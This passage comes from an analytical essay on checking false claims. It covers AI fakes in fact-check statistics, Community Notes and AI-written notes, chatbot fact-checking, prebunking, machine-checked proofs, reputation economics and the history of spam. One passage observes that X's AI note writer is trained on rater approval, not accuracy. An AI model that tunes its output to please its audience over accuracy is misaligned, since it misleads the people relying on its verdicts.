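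Full Fact warns that these monthly figures are not a rigorous count. Its 2025 annual review gives a total of just over 643 fact checks, or about 54 a month, so 27 would be half of an average month's total. That is twice the share it reported a year later. October 2025 may have been unusual, or "suspected" may be a looser test than the one used for the later figure.

The worldwide figure is higher still. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) examined 3,876 claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated between January and late July 2026, and found that 32 per cent involved AI. The estimates differ largely because they count different things:

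| Source | AI share | What it is a share of | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drolsbach and colleagues | 7% | Posts on X with a helpful note, 2023 to January 2025 | Misses fakes that users don't recognise as AI |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | 16% of images, 13% of videos | Misleading images and videos on X with notes, up to January 2026 | Misses unnoticed fakes and deleted posts |
| Full Fact | Nearly 25% | Its own fact checks, October 2026 | Depends on what one charity chooses to check |
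| ImageWhisperer | 32% | Fact-checked claims worldwide, January to July 2026 | Depends on what many organisations choose to check |

The upward trend is probably real, because the tools improved and spread during these years and Chrysidis and colleagues found a steady rise within a single platform. But fact-checkers investigate a tiny part of what circulates. Full Fact writes at most ten detailed checks a day and chooses claims by their potential for harm, according to *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack*. AI's share of a fixed number of checks can rise because AI fakes have replaced other topics, even if the total number of false claims stays the same.

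The way fact-checkers choose claims can greatly affect the share that are AI fakes. If they are three times as likely to pick an AI fake as another false claim, perhaps because it is striking or easy to disprove, then a 24 per cent share of their checks means that AI fakes make up only about 10 per cent of false claims. If they are a third as likely to pick one, because they often fail to recognise AI, the true share is about 49 per cent. Nobody knows which preference is closer to the truth. Even a reliable figure would cover only false claims, so it wouldn't show how often an ordinary user sees an AI fake.

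Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, based on research with the University of Westminster, assesses 112 AI-made or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026, which people in the UK had seen tens of millions of times in total. The researchers judged that 94 of the items (84 per cent) gave a substantially false or misleading impression and that the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. They then used a model of how false information causes harm to assess whether the items could lead to specific consequences, such as financial loss, damage to health or violence. They found substantial potential for at least one of these in 46 items (41 per cent) and little or none in the other 66.

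The 41 per cent can't be applied to AI fakes in general. Full Fact describes the items as a snapshot illustrating some of the possible effects, and a collection meant to illustrate harm probably contains more harmful items than a random one. An item also counts as harmful if it adds to the effect of many similar claims, which is hard to verify for any single post. On the other hand, a fake may do damage without convincing anyone. LSE's *Seeing is believing* (2025) argues that misleading images get much of their power from the political stories they support, so proving that a picture is fake may leave the story intact.

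## Checking claims, from courts and journals to crowds and AI

A false claim usually takes less time to make than to refute. Suppose an activist can invent an accusation of election fraud every minute, while a fact-checker needs three hours to reach the officials involved and find out what happened. In an eight-hour day, the activist makes 480 accusations and a team of ten fact-checkers checks about 27. AI probably widens the gap, because it speeds up invention more than investigation. But the fact-checkers only need to answer the accusations that people see and might act on.

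### How far a few checks can reach

A few claims get most of the attention online. Suppose views follow a Zipf distribution, in which the second most popular claim gets half as many views as the first, the third gets a third as many, and so on. If there are N claims and fact-checkers deal with the c most popular, the share of views they cover is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/c) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)

Checking the top 100 of 100,000 claims covers about 43 per cent of views. With a million claims, it covers about 36 per cent. A tenfold increase in claims therefore reduces coverage by only seven percentage points, and fact-checkers could restore it by checking about 270 claims instead of 100.

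This calculation assumes that one check deals with a whole claim. Suppose someone has a language model rewrite each of the top 100 claims in 100 ways, and each claim's views are split equally among its versions. Fact-checkers who treat every version as new would cover only 8 per cent of views with 100 checks. If they recognise the versions as one claim, which paraphrase-matching software can help them do, coverage returns to 43 per cent. Personalised falsehoods are a bigger problem. If 100,000 people each hear a different one, 100 checks cover 0.1 per cent of the audience, and fact-checkers can't see those a chatbot tells people in private.

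The calculation also assumes that the check comes in time. A false report that a polling station has closed does its damage within hours, but a false claim about a vaccine may circulate for decades. A refutation of the vaccine claim that takes a month to write can still answer most repetitions of it.

### Witch trials and the standard of proof

Courts are among the oldest institutions for checking claims, but they can strengthen belief in a falsehood if they accept bad evidence. European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750 and executed about 45,000 of them, according to figures cited in *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, 2024). People had believed in magic for centuries, but the idea that witches had made pacts with the devil and belonged to a conspiracy against Christian society was new.

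The friar Heinrich Kramer set out this theory in *Malleus maleficarum* (1487), a manual for finding and convicting witches. Printers issued thirteen more editions by 1520 and another fifteen between 1574 and 1620, when most books had only one edition. Kramer included endorsements from the pope and from theologians at Cologne, which gave the book prestige.

Doten-Snitker and colleagues compared the printing dates of witch-hunting manuals with the dates of witch trials in 553 Central European cities between 1400 and 1679. Cities took up witch-hunting after the manuals appeared, and were more likely to do so if neighbouring cities already had. Cosmos reports that each new edition of the *Malleus* coincided with an increase in trials in the city that printed it. War, bad harvests and religious conflict also contributed to the trials, and printers may have chosen cities where people were already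 worried about witches.

The manuals told judges to accept hearsay and dreams as evidence and to use torture. Torture makes confessions worthless as a test of guilt. If nine in ten guilty people and nine in ten innocent people confess under it, a judge learns nothing from a confession. Interrogators also demanded the names of accomplices, so each false confession supplied new suspects, who confessed in turn.

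Higher courts in some countries eventually stopped this by demanding better proof, without having to decide that witches did not exist. After the Spanish Inquisition burned people for witchcraft at Logroño in 1610, the inquisitor Alonso de Salazar Frías took statements from about 1,800 people who came forward under an offer of pardon. He looked for physical evidence to support their stories and found none. In 1614 the Inquisition's supreme council adopted strict rules of evidence. The Inquisition executed almost nobody for witchcraft after that, although local courts in Spain continued to execute people for it. In 1624 the Parlement of Paris, the appeal court for much of northern France, made appeals automatic in witchcraft cases.

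The Spanish rules came 127 years after the *Malleus*. Trials continued for longer in the Holy Roman Empire, where hundreds of small territories ran their own courts. This fits research cited by Doten-Snitker and colleagues linking divided legal authority to more persecution and strong central government to less.

### Societies and journals

Science developed a different arrangement, in which authors have to convince other specialists before a journal will publish their work. Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society in London, founded the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665 and chose most of its contents himself. In 1752 the Society began requiring a committee to approve every paper by vote, but warned readers that it did not vouch for the facts in them. It began to use written referees' reports in 1832. *Nature* did not require outside review for all its research papers until 1973.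 Outside review therefore took about three centuries to become normal across science.

Journals reverse the usual burden of proof, because an author who can't supply evidence doesn't get published. But large numbers of easily generated papers would still use up referees' time, and referees seldom repeat an experiment. They also miss mistakes in pure reasoning. In 2025 the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published an article claiming to settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) replied that the argument falls far short of a proof because it makes an unjustified assumption about all possible algorithms.

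### What professional fact-checks change

Unlike journals, fact-checkers investigate claims that are already public. Reading their work makes people's beliefs more accurate. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2021) tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Reading one reduced belief in the false claim by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

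Outside experiments, many people never see fact-checks or don't trust fact-checkers. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys in which more than half of American adults had never visited a fact-checking website and 70 per cent of Republicans thought fact-checkers were biased.

Fact-checkers also spend most of their effort on false claims, although people often doubt true ones. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that only 11 per cent of PolitiFact's articles and 29 per cent of Snopes's rate a claim true or mostly true. They collected posts on X that users had asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, to check in January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51 per cent true. Grok makes mistakes, but in a sample, a second chatbot agreed with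 84 per cent of its "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones.

If that figure is roughly right, a system that only flags falsehoods does nothing for about half the posts people ask about. It may also do some harm. Wack and Warren cite one experiment in which labelling some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate, and another in which fact-checks and media literacy lessons lowered trust in true information as well as false.

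### Community Notes

Professional fact-checkers are too few to examine most posts, so several platforms now ask their users to help. The best-studied system is X's Community Notes, which began as a pilot in January 2021. Any enrolled user can write a short note about a post, with a link to a source, and other enrolled users rate whether the note is helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

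To judge this, X fits a model to all the ratings:

rating of note n by user u ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the user tends to be, f_u is the user's viewpoint, and f_n is the note's slant. The model infers users' viewpoints from their past ratings, and these viewpoints mostly fall along the left-right spectrum of American politics. The last term therefore accounts for support from people who like a note because it suits their side. The note's helpfulness score, i_n, captures the remaining support, and X displays the note if that score is high enough.

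For example, suppose 80 per cent of raters are on the left. Every left-wing rater and no right-wing rater likes note A, while 70 per cent of each side likes note B. Note A wins a simple vote by 80 per cent to 70. But if the two sides count equally, A has 50 per cent support and B has 70, so B does better under a system like X's. Such a system makes it harder for fake accounts to push a note through by numbers alone, because some of them would need a record of voting with the other side.

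### Late notes and missing notes

Notes reduce sharing once they appear. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note, and compared each post that received one with similar posts that did not. Reposts fell by 46 per cent after the note appeared, but total reposts over the post's life fell by only 12 per cent. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the reposting happened before the note appeared.

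Other estimates are similar. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) puts the fall at almost half after a note appears and at 16 to 21 per cent overall. Chuai and colleagues found a fall of 62 per cent in the hours after a note appeared. They also found that authors deleted 17 per cent of posts with visible notes, against 10 per cent of posts whose notes stayed hidden. However, *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites another analysis by the same team that found no effect on engagement.

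Chuai and colleagues found that the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, while posts with notes got half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours on average. If the rate of reposting halves every 6.25 hours, a note that cuts later reposts by 62 per cent would prevent about 8 per cent of all reposts when it appears after 18.1 hours, and about 50 per cent when it appears after two hours.

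Most misleading posts never get a visible note. According to eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), NewsGuard found notes on only 13 of the posts it identified as spreading false claims about the midterms. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025 and introduced its own version of Community Notes. Mantzarlis looked up posts that the news agency AFP had debunked and found far fewer notes on Instagram than on X (*Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, 2026). Meta replied that its notes appear on twice as many posts a day as its old fact-checks did, but the low overlap with AFP's work suggests that notes and fact-checks often deal with different claims.

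| Posts | Share with a visible note |
|---|---|
| X posts with a proposed note, spring 2023 | 16.9% |
| X posts that users asked Grok to check, early 2026 | 3.3% |
| X posts debunked by AFP's US bureau since April 2025 | 20.5% |
| Instagram posts debunked by AFP's US bureau since April 2025 | 3.0% |
| X posts with false claims about the 2026 midterms | 6.9% |

The second row looks worse than it is, because about half of the posts users asked about were probably true and needed no correction.

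A rough calculation shows how much coverage matters. If false claims spread 10 per cent faster than true ones in the selection equation, checking has to remove about 9 per cent of their reposts to cancel that advantage. In the 2023 data, a note removed 12 per cent of a post's reposts, which would be enough if every false post had one. With notes on 17 per cent of posts, total reposts fall by only about 2 per cent, assuming posts with and without notes are equally popular.

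Requiring agreement also blocks accurate notes on the most partisan subjects. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes a false claim that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. The claim began with screenshots of the Associated Press website updating its totals. The agency, the state's governor and law enforcement officials disputed it. Several people and AI programs wrote notes, but none got enough support from both sides to appear.

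### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that write notes. Only people may rate them, a division of labour proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025). Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X's parent company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that the number of notes shown each day had risen by 86 per cent a year later. The company's own AI writer produced 52 per cent of the notes shown in June 2026. On posts where it and another writer both proposed notes, it was first 60 per cent of the time.

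AI has made notes easy to write, so the main limit is now the time volunteers have to rate them. A note needs about ten ratings before X will show it, and more than half of the undecided notes have fewer. The company's writer therefore skips posts that too few people are likely to see. This makes sense if a few posts get most of the views, as in the Zipf example, but it means that a campaign spread across many posts with few views each would get almost no notes.

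In the best outside test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 notes their program wrote between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human ones. The AI notes were at a disadvantage, because X let the program see a post only after users had flagged it, and later notes collect fewer ratings. Individual raters preferred the AI notes, by about 10 percentage points in the political centre and by less on the right. The program had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

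These studies measured whether raters approved of the notes, not whether the notes were accurate. X trains its AI note writer on notes that raters found helpful, which is a form of optimisation for effect. The drafting examples earlier showed that this improves accuracy only if the audience rewards accuracy. An audience that has to include both political sides is harder to please with slanted claims than an ordinary one. A 2024 study cited by Miller and colleagues found that 97 per cent of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but those notes were written by people, who had a large scientific literature on vaccines to cite.

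### Asking a chatbot

Many users ask a chatbot to check a post instead of waiting for a note. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted about 1.7 million English-language requests to Grok or Perplexity, another chatbot, to check posts on X between February and September 2025. In an early version of their paper, *@Grok Is This True?*, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers on 55 per cent of a sample of 100 posts, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 64 per cent. In a later sample of 188 posts, which Wack and Warren cite, the figures were 58 and 59 per cent. Grok therefore came close to the human standard in the later sample, but that standard was low because professionals often rated the same post differently. In the team's survey experiment, the chatbots' verdicts changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do.

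Chatbots are weakest on breaking news. Over five months from February 2026, Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about claims it was preparing to debunk, and recorded 39 major errors. Three of the five models treated a fake photograph of a damaged Ryanair window as real. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the error rate is unknown. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and OpenAI objected that the test didn't use the ordinary ChatGPT app.

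After Full Fact published its articles, some chatbots in the trial corrected themselves, often by citing those articles, so part of their apparent skill came from human fact-checkers. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study that likewise found that access to good evidence improved models' verdicts more than better reasoning did. DiResta's program often can't get that evidence because many state and local government websites block automated visitors. It then has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information elsewhere.

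A checker's errors matter more when it examines every post. Suppose a chatbot gives the right verdict on 80 per cent of true posts and 80 per cent of false ones. If half of the posts it checks are false, as is the case for those people ask about, 20 per cent of its "false" verdicts are wrong. If a platform ran it on all posts and 5 per cent were false, 83 per cent of its "false" verdicts would be wrong. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports that people believed true headlines less when an AI wrongly called them false, and believed dubious ones more when the AI was unsure.

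### Warning people in advance

Fact-checkers could avoid late corrections by warning people before they see a false claim, a method researchers call prebunking. In October 2026, Washington University in St. Louis announced the results of a study with the California Institute of Technology that used AI to write the warnings. *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) describes the experiment, which took place before the 2024 presidential election. Each of the 4,293 participants, all registered voters, read an article promoting one of five false rumours, such as that voting machines had been hacked. The articles were adapted from the right-wing site Breitbart. Beforehand, some participants read an AI-written article explaining why the rumour was wrong, and the rest read one about remote work.

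In the preprint *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024), average belief in the rumour, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among participants who did not read the warning and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who did. The difference of about half a point was smaller a week later but still statistically significant. Participants who read the warning also had more confidence in the national vote count at first, but that effect was no longer significant after a week. Warnings written entirely by AI worked as well as those that people had helped to revise.

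The warnings mostly stopped a false article from persuading people, but did little to change what people already believed. The test also favoured the warnings, because participants read one about the exact rumour just before they read the false article. A real campaign would have to guess which rumours are coming. That may be feasible for elections because, as DiResta points out, stories about dead voters and destroyed ballots return every time with new details. But advance warnings would not have helped against an invented accusation like the one in the Talarico video.

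The AI could also draw on reliable answers to common questions, written by the federal agency responsible for election security. Linegar and colleagues did not test whether the same method could turn people against a true report. A politician who expects an embarrassing story could try to use the method to discredit it in advance.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics shows what happens when claims take almost no effort to check. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of a puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In 3-SAT, each condition involves three true-or-false variables, and the task is to find values that meet every condition. OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted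 program checks every step against the rules of logic.

An AI can write a million wrong proofs at almost no cost, and the proof checker Lean will reject them all, however convincing they sound. Cheap generation helps here without threatening accuracy, because the AI can try many ideas and keep only those that pass the check. This works because a proof contains everything required to check it, whereas checking whether a video shows a fire in Belfast requires evidence from outside the video.

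People still have to check that the formal statement means what its authors intended. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found the Lean statement correct, although its bound is somewhat weaker than the paper's. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A headline saying that computers can now solve hard problems quickly would therefore badly mislead readers, even though the proof is correct.

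It is also much easier to write "machine-verified" than to write a proof. Mintpath describes *p-neq-np-lean*, a package in Lean's public index, as a machine-verified proof that P is not equal to NP. Arthanari (2026), in *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP*, claims the opposite. They can't both be right, and the question remains open. Mintpath's proof rests on two axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. According to the package description, both are established results, but Lean checks only what follows from them, so an error in either could make the conclusion false. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so a sceptical reader can examine these two before reading the rest of the proof.

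## Reputation for accuracy

Fact-checkers can examine only a small share of false claims, but checking one can help prevent others if people remember who made it. A newspaper caught inventing a story may lose readers for years. Fear of that loss can keep a publisher honest even about stories that nobody checks, as long as it can't easily start again under another name.

### When honesty pays

Economists analyse this as a repeated game, in which what people do now affects how others treat them later. Suppose an honest source earns h a month. A lie adds g to that month's income, but with probability d the audience finds out and leaves for good. Let δ be the value today of a dollar due next month, which is below 1 because the source is impatient or may not last that long. Future income is then worth δh/(1 − δ) today. A lie puts that sum at risk with probability d, so honesty pays when

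δ·d·h ≥ (1 − δ)·g

If h is 1, g is 2 and δ is 0.95, the source has future income worth 19 and can gain 2 by lying. Honesty pays if d is at least 2/19, or about 0.11. The ten fact-checkers in the earlier example checked 27 of 480 accusations, or about 6 per cent, which would be too few if they picked at random. Checking twice as many would be enough, even though nearly nine lies in ten would go undetected.

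AI can increase g by making lies more persuasive and reduce d by making fakes more convincing. If chatbots answer questions with a newspaper's facts and take half of its readers, h halves and the necessary chance of detection doubles to 0.21. Detection also requires feedback, since people in the experiments with AI advisers became wary of a bad adviser only if they learned the right answers.

Concern for its reputation does little to deter a source from lying if it doesn't expect to last. For a website set up a few weeks before an election, δ might be 0.6. Its future income is then worth only 1.5, so a lie that brings in 2 is profitable even if readers are certain to find out.

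Mistaken accusations also weaken the incentive to be honest, because honesty is worth less if it doesn't protect a source. Suppose an honest source has a 2 per cent chance each month of losing its audience over a false accusation. With the original numbers, the chance of detecting a lie must then be about 17 per cent, instead of 11, to deter lying.

### Starting again under a new name

So far, we have assumed that a source caught lying loses everything. If it can buy a new identity at price c and win back its audience at once, it risks only about c, and honesty is at least as profitable as lying only when δ·d·c ≥ g. If a new name costs a tenth of a month's income, a liar who is certain to be caught loses about 0.1 months' income and gains 2 months' income.

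In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) describe a woman who joined an online support group for people with eating disorders and invented an illness and an abusive boyfriend. When members found out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to another. In a different group, about 400 parents of premature babies discovered that one member's story was a hoax. Many stopped posting, and the group began asking newcomers to prove that they were parents, which deterred some of them.

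The parents' suspicion was a reasonable defence, though it hurt honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick show that people can still cooperate when identities are free if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have a good record. This discourages cheats from starting again under a new identity, because they would have to go through the worse treatment again. In their model, if a tenth of the players leave each round and new ones replace them, treating newcomers this way loses about 5 per cent of the gains from cooperation. They also prove that no other arrangement does much better in a large group where people sometimes make mistakes.

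A news site builds a reputation for accuracy by publishing accurate articles for months, while few people read them. AI makes these articles much cheaper to produce, as the fake newspaper DC Weekly showed. A propagandist can prepare a hundred such sites in advance and use each one for a single lie. A long publishing record is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it used to be, unless it includes expensive original reporting.

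If people must pay for identities, a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may exclude honest people who are poor, and a government can pay for thousands of accounts more easily than a student can pay for one. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single pseudonym for each community. An intermediary would check who the person is and certify the pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone can sign a paper inside a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Members would stay anonymous but could not escape a bad record by taking a new pseudonym.

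Ford and Strauss (2008) likewise blame disposable identities, not anonymity, for most failures of accountability online. They suggest handing out pseudonyms at gatherings that people attend in person, since nobody can be in two places at once. A language model could write life stories for a thousand fake people but couldn't get them pseudonyms, because they can't attend. However, real people can sell or lend their pseudonyms, and a campaign with money could rent them.

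### Merchants who shared news

Reputation deters cheating much more strongly if victims tell each other about cheats. Suppose an agent works equally for ten merchants and cheats one of them. If only that merchant stops hiring the agent, the agent loses a tenth of their income, and with the numbers above, cheating pays even when the victim always finds out. If all ten stop, an 11 per cent chance of detection is enough to keep the agent honest.

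The economist Avner Greif argued in 1989 that reputation kept agents honest among the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean. The traders relied on agents in distant ports, and hundreds of their letters survived in a Cairo synagogue. In Greif's account, they formed a coalition whose members shared news about agents and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member. An agent in Sicily who defrauded one trader could therefore expect to lose the business of all of them.

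Edwards and Ogilvie reject this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*. They argue that the traders used courts to enforce agreements and that none of Greif's examples shows that such a coalition existed. They accept that some traders belonged to a web of trusted associates, which helped with enforcement. According to Klein (2008), in *Did Avner Greif Misread the Geniza Documents?*, they also object that communication was too slow for the whole group to punish cheats.

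Greif replied in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* that a quantitative analysis of all the available primary sources contradicts the claim that law played a major part. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, adds that private enforcement matters in every economy but has mattered most where courts were ineffective. Both sides accept that reputation helped enforce contracts, and they disagree largely about how many traders took part in the punishment and how much the traders relied on courts.

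Group punishment could still have worked if slow letters were the only problem. If an agent cheats once and the other merchants take a year to hear of it, the chance of detection needed for the punishment to work rises in the example from 11 to about 19 per cent. An agent could do more harm by cheating several merchants before the news arrived, just as an online fraudster can deceive more people when a fact-check is late.

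Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1990) analysed how strangers could trade without everyone knowing everyone else's history. In their model, inspired by the medieval fairs of Champagne, a private judge keeps a record of traders who have cheated and not paid compensation. Traders pay to consult the record before a deal, and only those who consult it can bring a complaint afterwards. Cheats pay what they owe because an unpaid judgment would put off future partners. The record works only if people consult it and the judge can't be bribed, and the same conditions apply to ratings of news sites.

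The model shows that such a system could work, but it doesn't establish that the fairs used one. Edwards and Ogilvie argued in a separate 2012 article that public authorities, not private judges, enforced contracts at the Champagne fairs. The medieval evidence so far gives only limited support to the idea that reputation can replace law.

### How American newspapers became informative

In the better-documented history of American newspapers, news became more reliable as publishing became cheaper. According to *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006), 11 per cent of general daily newspapers in large American cities called themselves independent of a political party in 1870. By 1920, 62 per cent did, and they had 73 per cent of the circulation. These figures include papers that called themselves "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democrat". Without them, the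 1920 share was 40 per cent.

A paper can call itself independent and still be biased, so Gentzkow and colleagues also compared the coverage of two scandals that embarrassed Republican governments. In September 1872, the *New York Sun* published a letter suggesting that a congressman had bribed colleagues with shares in Crédit Mobilier, a railway construction company. Four of the Republican papers in the sample did not report the letter that month, although they alluded to it, and four others reported it about two weeks late. The *Albany Evening Journal* called the story a libel "invented by knaves" and "retailed by fools".

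In April 1922, news broke that the Republican government had leased oil land at Teapot Dome in Wyoming to a private company. It later emerged that the minister responsible had taken loans from oilmen. By the 1920s, papers rarely used news reports to accuse their opponents of lying. But three Republican papers printed nothing about the leases for more than two weeks. Party papers still suppressed bad news about their own side, though far more readers now had an independent paper that printed it.

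Gentzkow and colleagues explain the change with a model of an editor who has a story that hurts the paper's party. Printing it attracts C extra readers, each of whom brings in a in advertising and costs c to supply with a paper. It also costs the paper a political benefit, such as a printing contract, worth B. The editor prints the story if

C·(a − c) > B

Suppose the party would pay $200 to keep a story quiet and each extra reader is worth one cent. A paper that would gain 10,000 readers by printing the story would earn only $100, so it takes the $200 and suppresses it. A paper that would gain 40,000 readers would earn $400, so it prints the story.

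After 1870, American newspapers became cheaper to produce, gained readers and came to rely more on advertising. Papermakers switched from rags to wood pulp, and by 1910 newsprint cost about a fifth of what it had in 1870, adjusted for inflation. Faster presses also cut the cost of printing a page. Daily circulation rose from 2.6 million to 33 million between 1870 and 1920, and advertising grew from about half of newspapers' income in 1880 to 64 per cent in 1910. Independent papers had a larger share of circulation in larger cities, and Gentzkow and colleagues estimate that population growth accounts for about a third of the rise in that share.

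Cheaper paper, larger cities, advertising and competition all changed together, so the study can't separate their effects. In the model, newspapers can hide stories but not invent them, so it explains why papers printed more inconvenient truths better than why they would print fewer lies.

The comparison with AI is only partly encouraging. Wood pulp reduced the cost of printing each copy, so one paper could sell the same expensive report to far more people, and its reputation became more valuable. Generative AI reduces the cost of writing the articles, which helps thousands of small sites that each have little to lose. A big-city paper in the 1890s also needed a press that cost $40,000 to $80,000, and a publisher with that much invested could not disappear after a scandal and return the next day under another name.

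### Email spam

Email is the closest precedent for persuasive messages that cost almost nothing. In 1978, Gary Thuerk of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation sent an advertisement to about 400 people on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. Spam grew from about 7 per cent of all email in 2001 to more than half by 2003, according to estimates that the US Congress cited in its anti-spam law, the CAN-SPAM Act. The security company Kaspersky put the share at 85 per cent in 2009.

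Spam could be profitable even if almost everyone ignored it. Chris Kanich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated a network of hijacked computers and tracked nearly 350 million messages advertising a pharmacy. The messages led to 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,700. Postage of a hundredth of a cent per message would have cost about $35,000 and made the campaign unprofitable.

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring a sender's computer to solve a small puzzle for each email. But spammers could make hijacked computers do the work. Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated in 2004 that puzzles hard enough to stop spam would also stop many legitimate senders. Email providers relied instead on judging senders and messages.

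Efforts to stop spam began with blocking its senders. In 1997, Paul Vixie and colleagues started publishing a list of internet addresses that sent spam, and other mail servers used it to refuse messages from those addresses. Spammers responded by opening new accounts and sending from thousands of hijacked home computers, each with a clean record. They also forged the email addresses of respectable companies, so a bank could get the blame for messages it had never sent.

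Changing names was less effective against filters that analysed the message itself. *A Plan for Spam* (2002), by the programmer Paul Graham, described a filter that learned which words were common in a user's spam and which were common in the user's other mail. The filter caught more than 99 per cent of Graham's spam. Spammers then misspelled words, hid text in pictures and added passages from novels, so the filters had to keep learning.

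Authentication made sender reputation more reliable by making addresses harder to forge. With SPF, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publishes a list of the servers allowed to send mail from it. DKIM adds a digital signature that the receiving server can check. DMARC, introduced in 2012, lets the domain's owner tell other servers what to do with messages that fail these tests. Spammers can authenticate their own domains, so passing the tests doesn't show that a sender is honest, but it does allow a good or bad record to be attached to the right domain.

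New domains are cheap, so email providers distrust them. A business that starts sending from one usually "warms it up" with small mailings to earn trust before attempting large ones. Since 2024, Gmail has required anyone who sends its users more than 5,000 messages a day to authenticate those messages, offer an easy way to unsubscribe and keep the spam complaint rate below 0.3 per cent. A bulk sender can lose access to a very large audience within days.

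Law played a smaller part. The CAN-SPAM Act banned forged sender information and made companies let people opt out, but it allowed unsolicited advertising, and the peak in spam recorded by Kaspersky came six years later. In 2004, the Federal Trade Commission advised against a national "do not email" list because spammers could have used it to find addresses. Legal action worked better against the few parts of the business that were hard to replace. In 2011, Microsoft obtained court orders to shut down the servers controlling Rustock, a network able to send up to 30 billion messages a day, and worldwide spam fell sharply. That year, Kirill Levchenko and colleagues found that three banks, which spammers could not replace in minutes as they could a domain, handled the payments for 95 per cent of the spam-advertised drugs, software and imitation luxury goods in their study.

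By 2024, spam made up 47 per cent of email, according to Kaspersky, but most people saw little of it. Google said in 2023 that Gmail blocked more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. Spam is still cheap to send, but senders can no longer count on reaching an inbox.

Generative AI has not visibly increased spam's share of email. The security company Barracuda estimated that AI wrote about half of the spam it detected in April 2025. Yet Kaspersky's figure for spam's share was slightly lower in 2024 than in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Writing was never the main difficulty for spammers, and a sending domain's reputation doesn't depend on how well its messages are written.

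Targeted fraud is a bigger worry, because a criminal who needs to deceive only one accountant sends too few messages to get a reputation for lying. In an experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) with 101 people, 54 per cent of those sent a personalised message written by AI clicked a link in it, compared with 12 per cent for a generic message. Americans reported losing about $2.8 billion in 2024 to frauds in which criminals impersonated colleagues or suppliers by email.

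Email also had two advantages that news lacks. Nearly everyone agrees that they don't want spam, and a mail provider gains by removing it, whereas a social platform may profit from a false story that holds people's attention. Spam filters mostly measure whether people want a message, not whether it is true, so reputation protects accuracy only when audiences punish inaccuracy. A newsletter full of false medical claims can have an excellent sender reputation if its subscribers open every issue.

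### What sharing false news costs

Several experiments suggest that audiences trust a source less after it shares a false story. Altay, Hacquin and Mercier (2020), in *Why do so few people share fake news?*, showed Americans three or four news stories from an invented outlet or a fictional acquaintance and asked how much they trusted the source. Trust was about one point lower on a seven-point scale after three true stories followed by a false one than after the three true stories alone. Following three false stories with a true one raised trust by only 0.3 points, about a third as much as the false story had lowered it.

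People also seemed to expect this penalty. In another experiment, about two-thirds of participants said they would want at least $10 to share a typical false story. They asked for more to share it under their own name than to have an anonymous account show it to the same contacts. Since the contacts would see the story either way, the difference probably reflects concern for reputation.

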